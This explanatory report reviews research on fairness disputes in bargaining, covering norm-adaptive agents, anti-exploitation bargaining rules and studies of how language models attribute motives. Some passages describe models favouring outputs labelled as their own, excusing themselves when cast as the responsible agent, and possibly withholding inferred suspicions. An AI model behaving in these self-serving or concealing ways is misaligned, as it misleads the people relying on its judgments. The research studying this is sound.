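In Kohnz's model, two bargainers have no outside standard of fairness to appeal to, so Kohnz calls a person biased if their own view of fairness gives them more than the other person's view would. By that definition, if B is biased compared with A, then A is equally biased compared with B. If A thinks their own principle is better, A needs an argument for it other than B's self-interest.

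### Treating bias as malice

People can sincerely believe a claim that self-interest has shaped, so even good evidence of B's self-interest is not good evidence that B is dishonest. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 people in B's position would ask for 50. Of these, 10 are exploiters, 30 sincerely believe in equal shares only because they stand to gain, and 10 would believe in them anyway. Self-interest therefore explains 40 of the 50 claims, but only 10 are in bad faith. If A mistakes self-interest for bad faith and punishes all 40 people, 30 of them will be honest.

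The same confusion can affect how people see whole groups. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that within countries, richer people are more meritocratic. People who have done well may honestly come to believe that effort deserves reward. The same pattern would appear if the rich were defending their money with a principle they don't believe in, so a critic can't infer bad faith from the pattern alone.

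A would learn more from how B acted when an equal split meant B got less. If B did most of the work on an earlier project and still shared the proceeds equally, greed is a poor explanation for asking for 50 now. If B demanded a larger share that time, self-interest probably affects which principle B favours. But that wouldn't prove that B is lying, because people don't always notice when their principles change with their interests.

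## How can an agent respond to a different fairness view without needless punishment?

An agent that meets an unexpected demand can check whether the demand follows some other acceptable principle before treating it as cheating. Or it can leave that question open and respond so that the other party gains nothing by asking for too much. Researchers have tested the check on simple trained agents, while the case for deterrence rests mainly on calculation and argument. Checking leaves an agent open to exploitation, and deterrence sometimes ruins a deal between two honest parties.

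### Agents that punish a norm they do not share

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) considered what might happen if two companies separately trained AI systems to negotiate for them, without agreeing on what counts as fair. They described each system's view of fairness as a *welfare function*, a formula that ranks outcomes for a group, for instance by the total payoff or the lowest payoff.

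In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky, and get nothing if they choose differently. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 to 4, but Stravinsky gives the higher minimum payoff, 2 to 1. Under a third formula, which multiplies the payoffs, tossing a coin between the two is best, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 4.5, compared with 4 for either composer alone. All three formulas are impartial, since none depends on which player gets which payoff.

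Impartial formulas disagree here because the payoffs are asymmetric. If one option paid the players 3 and 2 and the other paid 2 and 3, every impartial formula would recommend a fair coin toss. Impartiality also rules out some demands. Suppose the first option paid 15 and 10 and the second paid 1 and 11. The second player would do slightly better under the second option, but it has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality, and Stastny and colleagues point out that no impartial formula would choose it. The second player could not defend insisting on it as a different view of fairness.

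To see how trained agents would cope, Stastny and colleagues adapted a tit-for-tat algorithm by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. The original agent always aimed for the highest total payoff, while the adapted one can aim for whatever its designers' welfare function ranks highest. It works like this:

1. In training, the agent learns how both players would act if they were maximizing the welfare function.
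2. It also learns a way of playing that keeps its partner's payoff as low as possible, for use as punishment.
3. During the game, it compares what its partner gets from each move with what the partner would have got by cooperating as the welfare function requires.
4. If the partner seems to be profiting from a departure, the agent punishes it for a while and then goes back to cooperating.

The researchers paired agents that they had trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these pairs usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different functions did much worse. The researchers gave the top score to any outcome that was best by either function, so the low scores don't result from the scoring favoring one function over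 the other.

Designers can cause the same problem without choosing a principle. Stastny and colleagues also used a learning algorithm with no explicit welfare function, in which each agent accounts for how its partner is learning. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, some training runs settled on one outcome and some on the other, so agents from different runs often failed to cooperate.

When two tit-for-tat agents with different functions played Bach and Stravinsky, neither treated the other as a cheat, because a player who chooses differently from its partner gets nothing and so doesn't profit from the mismatch. But the agents had no way of responding to a disagreement, so they could go on choosing differently and getting nothing.

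The agents did punish each other in a more complicated game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The total payoff is highest if they always go for the cooperation coin. A welfare function that also penalizes inequality lets the agent that gains less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

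Here the agents classified some of their partners' moves as defection (breaking a cooperative arrangement) and punished them. The partners had been following an impartial welfare function, but a different one from the punisher's.

The scores in the coin game show how much the outcome depended on which view each agent held. A score of 1 is the best possible outcome by at least one of the functions, and 0 is complete failure. The last row and column show agents that accept both functions, which the next part explains.

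| First player accepts | Second player accepts only the total | Second player accepts only the inequality-averse function | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the inequality-averse function | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two players with opposite views of fairness scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player held which view. The rules of the game suggest why. If the player who gains less from the cooperation coin cares about inequality, it will take extra coins, and a partner who cares only about the total will punish it. If the players swap views, the one who gains less takes no extra coins, and its partner would have allowed it to take them anyway. The mismatch is then harmless because each player holds the view that favours the other. People tend to adopt the view that favours themselves, so human disputes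 are more likely to resemble the pair that scored 0.12.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that mutual punishment can become permanent. Suppose two agents in a repeated game each follow their own welfare function and punish any departure from it forever. Each would do as well as possible with a like-minded partner. But under certain conditions, when they meet each other, one eventually departs from what the other expects and is punished for it, and soon both are punishing each other permanently.

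These agents were small neural networks, not language models, and they ran a fixed test for cheating. They had no view about their partners' honesty, so the experiment does not show AI agents attributing bad faith. But the coin-game agents could classify a partner only as cooperating on their own terms or defecting, so they could count a partner with a different principle as a defector. Naive realists make a similar mistake when they overlook the possibility that someone sincerely holds another principle.

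### Checking for another norm first

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave the agent a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. They call such agents *norm-adaptive*. The agent now goes through these steps:

1. It starts by following one function from its list, which it can choose at random or by preference.
2. If the partner's behaviour doesn't fit, the agent checks whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function. If so, it draws again from its own list.
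3. It punishes only if the partner is really defecting.

If A reasoned in this way, A might list two acceptable principles, shares in proportion to work and equal shares. If B asked for 50, the demand would fit equal shares but not the proportional principle, so A would have no reason to punish B. If B asked for 80 after doing 30 per cent of the work, the demand would fit neither principle, and A could treat it as an attempt to take advantage.

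With this change, pairs in the Bach and Stravinsky game failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common, and otherwise did nearly as well as the game allowed. In the coin game, letting one player accept both functions raised the worst pair's score from 0.12 to either 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player became flexible. One flexible agent can therefore prevent most of the damage even if its partner stays rigid.

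The check tests only what a partner does, not why. An exploiter who asks for 50 because equal shares happen to give them more passes as easily as someone who has always believed in equal shares. This helps if A wants to avoid punishing honest people, because A no longer has to guess B's motive. But A will also give in to some dishonest people.

Stastny and colleagues show that a flexible agent can be exploited in this way. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, if the first player accepts both functions and its partner accepts only the one that favours Stravinsky, both players get 2. The first player gets 2 instead of 4 because it was willing to compromise. The partner gained by accepting fewer functions, so the first player might do the same next time. If both do so, they get nothing.

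An agent could concede less by drawing its favourite function more often than the others, but it would then clash more often with partners who dislike that function. Stastny and colleagues argue that no strategy avoids this trade-off completely. Suppose each agent's strategy is the best response to a partner with the same fairness view. When two agents with different views meet, each can then get at most the smaller of the payoffs it would receive under the two views. If a strategy does better than that against holders of other views, someone can exploit it.

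One view gives A 70 and B 30, and the other gives each of them 50. The limit is therefore 50 for A and 30 for B, which leaves 20 of the 100 unused, the same 20 they were arguing about.

The approach is also limited in practice because designers have to write the list, and because the agents in these experiments knew exactly how much each outcome was worth to their partners, which A doesn't know about B. If B turned down other work to join the project, a demand that looks excessive to A might follow a principle on A's list once A counted that sacrifice.

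### Accepting an unfair bargain without rewarding it

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain the agent considers fair. This rule doesn't require a list of acceptable principles.

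Yudkowsky's example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times by agents who can read each other's programs and so can make binding agreements. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The first player thinks both should cooperate in every round, but the second thinks this slightly favours the first.

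| First player gets | Second player gets | What the outcome is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | What the first player thinks is fair |
| 11 | 13 | What the second player thinks is fair |
| 10 | 11 | A bargain that both can accept under the rule |
| 8 | 8 | What they get without an agreement |

If the first player accepted 11 and 13, other agents would have a reason to adopt, or pretend to hold, fairness views that favoured them. Accepting 10 and 11 gives them no such reason, because the second player gets 11, less than the 12 it would have received by agreeing with the first player. Likewise, from the second player's point of view, the first player gets 10 instead of the 11 it would have received by agreeing with the second. Both are disappointed but do better than the 8 they would get by refusing.

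The players can look for such a bargain by making concessions that don't reward the other side for holding out. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a player starts from the outcome it considers fair, 100 each, then offers to accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other player, then 96 and 98. Each step lowers both payoffs, so the other player gains nothing by holding out. If the other player does the same from its own starting point, they should be able to reach an agreement unless one of them has an extreme view of what is fair.

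For A and B, the rule allows any bargain that gives B less than 30 and A less than 50. They could take 49 and 29, for instance, and throw away the other 22. A would have to be sure that B ended up worse off overall. Yudkowsky notes that a worse bargain doesn't deter anyone who can make up the loss elsewhere. B could do that by taking a second job with someone else at the same rate.

### The same rule as a lottery

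A can also apply the idea alone by accepting an unfair demand only some of the time. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) describes this version, which Yudkowsky had explained earlier in a work of fiction.

B demands 50, and A thinks B's fair share is 30. If A accepted with a probability of 0.6, B would expect 0.6 × 50 = 30, the same as from asking for 30. A therefore accepts with a slightly lower probability, say 0.58. B now expects 29, which is less than the 30 A would have accepted for certain. A also expects 29, and would have got nothing by refusing outright.

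Larger demands should leave B with less. Suppose A takes 1 unit off B's expected payoff for every 20 that B asks for beyond 30:

| B demands | Probability that A accepts | B expects | A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 29.5 | 44.3 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 29 | 29 |
| 70 | 0.40 | 28 | 12 |
| 90 | 0.30 | 27 | 3 |

B can do the same if A makes the demand. B thinks A's fair share is 50, so if A insists on 70, B could accept with probability 0.7. A would then get 49 on average, and B would get 21.

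Under this rule, A does not need the previous section's calculation of how likely B is to be an exploiter. As Samin presents it, A should accept an offer with the same probability whatever led to it. In Yudkowsky's story, children practise by dividing 12 sweets. An unfair offer is no reason to try to destroy everything the other child might gain, because "It could be an honest mistake".

This rule also reduces the harm done by A's own errors. In the previous section, a tiny misjudgement could turn acceptance into refusal. Here, if A decided that B's fair share was 31 instead of 30, the highest safe probability of accepting would rise only from just under 0.60 to just under 0.62.

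People punish unfair offers more harshly than the rule requires. *Ultimatum Game*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, lists how often responders in one set of experiments accepted each share of $10. They accepted $3 in 45 per cent of cases and $1 in 20 per cent. If $5 is fair, they would accept these offers just under 71 and 56 per cent of the time under the rule. A proposer who offered these responders $3 could expect to earn $3.15 on average, far less than the $4.80 from offering $5.

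The extra severity may be sensible if some people are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, so a proposer who offers it can expect $4.90. If more than 1 in 14 responders would accept it with probability 0.9, offering $3 becomes more profitable on average than offering $5. The others then need to refuse more often to remove the incentive to offer $3. So knowing that B would lose by asking A for 50 isn't enough for A if B has learned from more generous partners that such demands are usually profitable.

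### The price when both sides are honest

The lottery protects A but leaves a 42 per cent chance that A and B get nothing, when any split between 70/30 and 50/50 would have been better for both. This risk discourages another attempt if B is an exploiter, but if B sincerely believes in equal shares, A is deterring someone who wasn't trying to take advantage.

The threat of loss probably won't keep B's sense of fairness from drifting toward B's interests, because rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias in the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues. The lottery can make it unprofitable to pretend to have a fairness view, but people who don't notice their own bias may not respond to the incentive.

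The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule in a comment on Yudkowsky's post: each side receives what the *other* side thinks is fair for it. If B thinks A should get 50 and A thinks B should get 30, then A gets 50 and B gets 30. Neither can gain by claiming to deserve more, because neither sets its own share.

| How they settle B's demand for 50 | A expects | B expects | Lost |
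|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Armstrong's rule | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| A reduced bargain under Yudkowsky's rule | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| A accepts with probability 0.58 | 29 | 29 | 42 |
| A refuses | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The argument by Stastny and colleagues also leads to Armstrong's 50 and 30 as the limit. Instead of destroying the missing 20, A and B could hold a draw with a 50 per cent chance of a 70/30 split, a 30 per cent chance of 50/50 and a 20 per cent chance of no deal. This gives A 50 and B 30 on average, and the deal fails less than half as often as when A runs a lottery alone. But both have to agree to the draw in advance.

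Another commenter suggested giving the unused part to a third person, so that nobody wastes it. That works only if A and B can't get the money back through a bribe.

The weakness of Armstrong's rule is that B gets 30 whatever B says about A's share. If B announced that A deserves only 10, A would get 10. B might do this out of spite or use it as a threat. One commenter defended Yudkowsky's rule because even a tiny penalty gives B a reason not to understate what A should get. The same commenter thought the penalty could shrink toward zero between agents who can read and trust each other's decision procedures. The two rules would then give almost the same result.

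Some waste may be unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining method can both capture all the available gains and give people no incentive to lie about what they want. Lying about what one considers fair raises the same problem. Yudkowsky aimed to waste as little as possible while keeping honesty worthwhile.

### What the rule takes for granted

Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has a definition of fairness, and an agent following the rule defends that definition whether or not it is reasonable. If A were convinced that B deserved only 10 and B demanded 50, A would reject the demand, and the deal would fail, more than 80 per cent of the time. A naive realist could therefore do a lot of damage even while following the rule perfectly.

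The same problem comes up in the online discussion *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum*. One participant imagines a responder in a $10 game who promises to reject offers below $8 with just enough probability to make $8 the proposer's best offer. The same formula protects a responder who wants $5. The participant calls both policies threats but allows that threats can be good.

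An agent could moderate its view of fairness when others keep rejecting it. But if its idea of the other side's fair share rises with every refusal, the other side has a reason to refuse. In the discussion of Samin's post, a commenter warned that agents who never adjust might lose almost as much in complicated real disputes as agents who never give in. Samin thinks that children who are learning to share should converge on a common standard, but that adults dealing with strangers probably shouldn't change theirs. This resembles the trade-off Stastny and colleagues found between flexibility and safety from exploitation.

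The lottery also has to be final. Suppose A draws a refusal and B then offers to take 30. A would like to accept, but if B knows that A will, B can expect 0.58 × 50 + 0.42 × 30 = 41.6 by asking for 50 first, well above the 30 that A thinks fair. Samin suggests turning down early offers, explaining the policy and drawing lots only over the other side's best offer. That helps against haggling, but A still can't tell whether B lowered the figure as a tactic or because B learned something new.

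Another objection is that the other side may not respond to the rule at all. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that A chooses a policy without adapting it to B's, because adapting would make A exploitable. B may reason the same way, commit to 50 before learning A's policy, and hope that A is the sort of person who gives in. Samin answers that such commitments are a mistake, since B does worse by making them. DiGiovanni later replied that B has to decide before knowing this, and might reasonably have expected A to behave differently.

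DiGiovanni raises a similar problem for Yudkowsky's step-by-step concessions. DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure is valuable if both sides follow it, because they avoid a breakdown without rewarding excessive demands. But one side may decline to take part. Suppose B expects A to back down from a real confrontation. If B agrees to the procedure, A has less to fear from a clash and may ask for more, so B may prefer to keep the risk of a breakdown. A could promise not to ask for more, but B would have to verify what A would have asked for if B had refused.

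### Limiting the damage without agreeing on fairness

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, is working on ways to make the consequences of a disagreement less severe without resolving it. Researchers call these *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off, whatever strategies the agents started with. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) counts it as an advantage that the agents don't have to agree on what is fair.

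In one of the agenda's examples, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either can see what the other has done. The demands add up to 120 per cent, just as A's 70 units and B's 50 add up to 120. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both sides would keep their demands but agree beforehand on a less destructive outcome if the demands clashed. A and B, for instance, might agree to take 25 units each in that case and give up the other 50. Each would get less than it thinks fair, but that is better than nothing, and neither would have to accept the other's view of fairness.

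Making failure less harmful may encourage tougher demands. If B knows that it will still get 25 after a clash, it might ask for 60. A would then have been better off without the arrangement. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore includes research on how each side could show that taking part has not raised its demands. The basic idea is for each side to bargain as if failure would be as bad as it was without the arrangement.

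DiGiovanni and colleagues had already described conditions under which agents would choose such an arrangement for their own benefit. The arrangement leaves neither side worse off than if that side had given in completely. For A and B, this guarantee matters little at first, because giving in completely could mean getting nothing, which is also what they get when the deal fails. It would matter more if the failed deal led to years of retaliation, since those losses would come on top of the 100.

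## What motives do language models attribute to others?

Language models judging someone else's conduct tend to attribute less selfishness and malice than people do, although the best evidence comes from stories about whistleblowers. Models readily attribute malice when a story gives a reason for it. No published study appears to have asked a model that is a party to a dispute why the other side made its claim, so we don't know whether models are as charitable when they have a stake in the outcome.

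### A doctor who reports a colleague

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story that Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues earlier gave to human participants. Dr Schmitt, a physician, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers rate twelve statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements are about duty, three about concern for others, three about self-interest and three about a wish to harm or humiliate people. Self-interest here means wanting a personal advantage, which is closer to greed than to unnoticed bias.

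Wu and Shi compared ratings from 867 people with ratings from Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model that answered as 200 simulated people in each version of the story. They also tested four of Anthropic's Claude models. The table shows how far the models' ratings were from the human ones when Dr Bauer reported the fraud.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 higher | 0.59 to 1.59 higher |
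| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.10 to 1.46 lower |
| Intent to harm | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.08 to 1.71 lower |
| Duty, if he told the newspaper | 1.36 higher | 0.47 to 1.21 higher |

Gemma did not always rate motives favourably. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, it rated him below the human average on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. Both Gemma and people rated his intent to harm highest when he went to the newspaper, but Gemma's rating was lower.

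*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested five other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an earlier experiment with the same story. The models mostly ranked Dr Bauer's moral character much as people did, but rated his motives differently. In one comparison, people rated a doctor who reported 0.66 points higher on intent to harm than one who kept quiet, and no higher on concern for others. All five models rated the doctor who reported higher on concern for others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while their ratings of intent to harm differed little and in no consistent direction.

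People who saw more intent to harm also tended to think worse of Dr Bauer's character, and that link was weaker in four of the five models. A model's judgment of whether someone behaved well can therefore match people's judgment even if it is less suspicious of the motive. Similarly, knowing that A's agent shares A's opinion of a 50/50 split would not tell us how the agent judges B.

### What the model represents and what it answers

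A low rating for malice could mean that the model doesn't infer malice, or that it does but has learned in training not to mention it. The second possibility would be more worrying in a negotiating agent, which might act on a suspicion it never expressed.

Wu and Shi separated the two with *linear probes*. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to judge whether the text has some property. The method had five steps:

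1. The researchers wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, identical except for the sentence saying why the person acted.
2. For each motive, they trained a probe to recognize from Gemma's activations whether a text stated that motive.
3. They gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer with a statement to rate, and applied the probe at the point where Gemma was about to answer. This gave the internal reading.
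4. At the same point, they took the probability that Gemma gave to each digit from 1 to 6 and calculated the average rating.
5. They put both results on a scale where 1 is the level of texts that state the motive and 0 is the level of texts that state its opposite. They treated concern for others as the opposite of self-interest, and duty as the opposite of intent to harm.

An answer well below the internal reading would suggest that the model was withholding something, and one well above it would suggest that it was adding something.

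| Motive | Told compliance office: internal | Told compliance office: answer | Told authorities: internal | Told authorities: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Gemma's ratings and the internal readings are both close to zero for self-interest and intent to harm. Gemma rated malice low because its activations contained little sign of it along the directions that the probes measured. Its ratings for duty and concern for others are far higher than the internal readings. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer as more dutiful than people who were explicitly described as acting from duty.

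The result for malice depends on whether the probe could have detected malice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the answer by 0.20.

The evidence on self-interest is weaker. Adding a sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a position raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03, so the self-interest probe may miss motives that a story implies but doesn't state. Gemma may also be withholding a little of the intent to harm that it attributes. The gaps of 0.12 and 0.15 in the table are not statistically significant, but each lies at the edge of its 95 per cent interval.

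Wu and Shi also altered the activations directly. Pushing them toward the texts about harm raised the ratings for intent to harm to the human level, but it also raised those for self-interest almost to the human level. Pushing toward self-interest raised both ratings too. If other models work the same way, a developer who makes an agent quicker to notice selfishness could also make it quicker to see malice, and so less able to tell a greedy B from a B who wants A to suffer.

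The researchers acknowledge four limits. A probe detects only one kind of signal, so a reading near zero doesn't show that the model lacks information about the motive. The comparison depends on where zero is set on the scale, although two other choices gave similar results for duty, concern for others and intent to harm. The researchers wrote the 70 events themselves with help from a language model, though three volunteers later agreed with the intended motive in 98 per cent of their judgements. They could examine the internals of only one fairly small model, because Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models.

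A comparison with Gemma before its final training was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether that training made the model charitable. Wu received support from an Anthropic research programme, but Anthropic had no role in the study.

### How little it takes to make a model suspicious

People rating a list of motives may agree with some they would never have thought of. Brotzeller and colleagues had therefore also asked 201 people to explain in their own words why an insurance employee, named Stephan or Stephanie, had either reported colleagues who misled customers or kept quiet about them. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of that story.

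Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Such a wish appeared in 0 to 1 per cent of Gemma's completions. The figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent when the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, but was 0 to 7 per cent when they instead added an equally long sentence about him moving an armchair.

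Gemma's written completions did not consistently show the extra benevolence found in its ratings. They named concern for others more often than people did when Stephan reported internally (87 per cent against 49), but less often when he told the regulator (19 per cent against 54). In both cases, they named duty about half as often as people did. When Stephan kept quiet, all of Gemma's completions named self-interest, compared with 81 per cent of the human answers. The absence of malice from Gemma's attributions is thus the more consistent finding, and it concerns someone with no obvious reason to be malicious.

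A model would probably be less charitable toward B than the whistleblower stories suggest, because B does have an obvious reason to be greedy. A's account could make the model even less charitable. For example, A might tell an agent that B has resented A since losing a promotion. This is much like the sentence about Stephan's grudge, except that it comes from B's opponent instead of a neutral narrator.

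In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), language models gave people less personal credit for success and more personal blame for failure when asked about two people together than when asked about one alone. Disputes over shares involve this kind of comparison.

### Do models discount self-serving claims?

An agent that interprets others charitably can be exploited, so it also has to notice when a speaker has something to gain. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to test whether models from 2024 and early 2025 do this.

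In the first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots a picture contained. The second player had harder pictures with the same answers. After guessing, the second player saw either advice from the first player or the first player's actual answer, which the second player had "spied". As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their guesses less toward advice than toward a spied answer, as people do. They also moved their guesses further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for one. The models were easier to influence when they reasoned in writing first. In three of four cases, they then moved more than 60 per cent of the way to the other player's number, compared with about 35 per cent for people.

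The second experiment was about recommendations in finance, property and medicine. Sixteen speakers, who combined four levels of closeness to the listener with four incentives, each recommended an option, and the model judged how good the option was. Wu and colleagues compared these judgements with a mathematical model in which a speaker chooses words according to a joint reward:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

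A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 cares only about themselves. A rational listener judges a recommended option by comparing how likely this speaker would be to recommend it if it were good and if it were bad.

Four large models that answered without extended reasoning matched this calculation closely, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91. Correlations were lower for models trained to reason at length, at 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when someone made the recommendation to the model itself, but −0.14 when it was advising a user who had received the recommendation. A negotiating agent also acts for a user, so a model that judges motives well when it is the one being addressed may not judge them well when it negotiates for A.

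In the third experiment, three models judged products from 300 real sponsorship segments in YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Their judgements hardly matched the calculation, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.19, and the match was worse for longer segments. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to 0.31 at best. The low correlations mean that a model's opinion of a product had little to do with how far it trusted the channel or how much it thought the channel gained, not that the models believed the adverts.

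None of this tests whether a model can tell a sincere claim from a strategic one. In the formula, speakers choose words for their effect, so it can't represent someone whose interests have changed what they honestly believe. An agent that judged B this way could sensibly give B's opinion of 50/50 less weight as evidence of what is fair, but it would treat every self-serving claim as a tactic.

Telling a model to look for incentives helped with paid advertising, but it might backfire in a dispute, because B gains from a 50/50 split whether B is greedy or sincere.

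### Do models assume that others agree with them?

A person who underestimates how many sincere people disagree will see too much bad faith. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested older language models for a related mistake, the false consensus effect. They used four stories from a 1977 study by Lee Ross, who later helped develop the theory of naive realism.

In one story, a class votes on whether students should write a term paper alone or in teams of three who share a grade. The researchers told the model which option it had chosen and asked how many people would choose the same. When Claude 3 Opus was told it had chosen to work alone, it estimated that 60 per cent of people would prefer to work alone. That estimate was 40 per cent when it was told it had chosen teams. GPT-4's estimate hardly changed. In three of the four stories, each of the four models tested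 gave a higher estimate for an option when it had supposedly chosen that option, though the effect was usually weaker than in people.

Choi and colleagues assigned the choices because the models often gave the same answer every time when they chose freely. The result is therefore a poor test of a model's own convictions, but the setup is fairly close to the job of an agent that argues for an assigned position. An agent that A has told to argue for 70/30 may also come to overestimate how many people share that position.

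A charitable default would only partly make up for this. In the earlier example with 100 partners, A thought that 20 were exploiters and that only 5 per cent of sincere people would ask for 50, so the probability of bad faith was 0.71. If a more charitable agent assumed 5 exploiters but made the same mistake about sincere people, the probability would be 0.34. But if it thought that only 1 per cent of sincere people would ask for 50, the probability would be 0.72, even though it still assumed only 5 exploiters.

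Models may make such mistakes because they recognize too few reasonable answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes dilemmas about allocating donor kidneys on which people persistently disagreed, while models tended to settle on a single recommendation. But different models often settle on different answers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of models given the same moral scenarios agreed on only 63 to 77 per cent of them. Two agents from different companies could therefore each be consistent about what is fair and still disagree.

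Language models can become more confident of winning as they argue. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 debates on policy questions and privately estimate their chance of winning after each speech. The average estimate rose from 73 per cent after the opening speech to 83 per cent after the last. Two opponents' estimates should add up to 100 per cent, but these averages imply totals of about 146 per cent at first and 167 per cent at the end. The equivalent total for human negotiators in Neale and Bazerman's arbitration study was 136 per cent.

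The models became more confident even when they debated identical copies of themselves, and even after the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent. But Prasad and Nguyen measured whether the models expected to win, and a debater can expect to win without believing that its side is right.

Models' moral judgements can also be easy to change. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that on factual questions, pressure toward the right answer worked better than pressure toward the wrong one. On moral questions, the direction made almost no difference. GPT-4o gave in more often when it could reason at length. Giving in this way is the opposite of a naive realist's stubbornness, but it may not help B, because the agent hears mostly from A, who therefore has more opportunity to apply pressure.

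### Do models have a bias blind spot?

There is little direct evidence on what motives language models attribute to others. In *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us*, Bentley, Evans and Naughtin used the bias blind spot to study implicit social bias, which was more evident in language models' ratings than in people's. People were also more blind to the likelihood of this bias in AI than in themselves. However, social bias in such ratings doesn't show whether a model exempts itself from a fault it sees in its opponent.

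Models readily admit mistakes when told they are wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then learned the answer and explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more often than the others when explaining its mistakes, but it was also the least accurate model, and the most confident when judging without knowing the answer. An agent might therefore apologize fluently for misjudging one partner and then misjudge the next in the same way.

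Models also favour themselves, and instructions don't easily correct this. They score a text more highly when it is labelled as their own than when it is labelled as another model's, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" barely reduced their preference for themselves. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was a different system, it tended to prefer that system, so the favouritism seems to depend partly on the identity given in the prompt. An agent introduced as A's representative might favour A in much the same way, but these experiments did not involve clients or fair shares.

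### When the model is a party

The whistleblower studies put the model in the position of a bystander. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how much position matters. The researchers wrote 200 accounts of tasks that went wrong for unclear reasons. In half, an agent was working for a human user, and in the other half, one agent was carrying out another's plan. A model read each account twice, once as the agent responsible and once as an outside reviewer, and each time decided whether to blame the agent or something external, such as vague instructions.

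The table shows how many times in 100 cases a model excused the agent when put in the agent's place but blamed the agent when acting as a reviewer, and how many times it did the reverse.

| Model | With a user: excused itself | With a user: reverse | Two agents: excused itself | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
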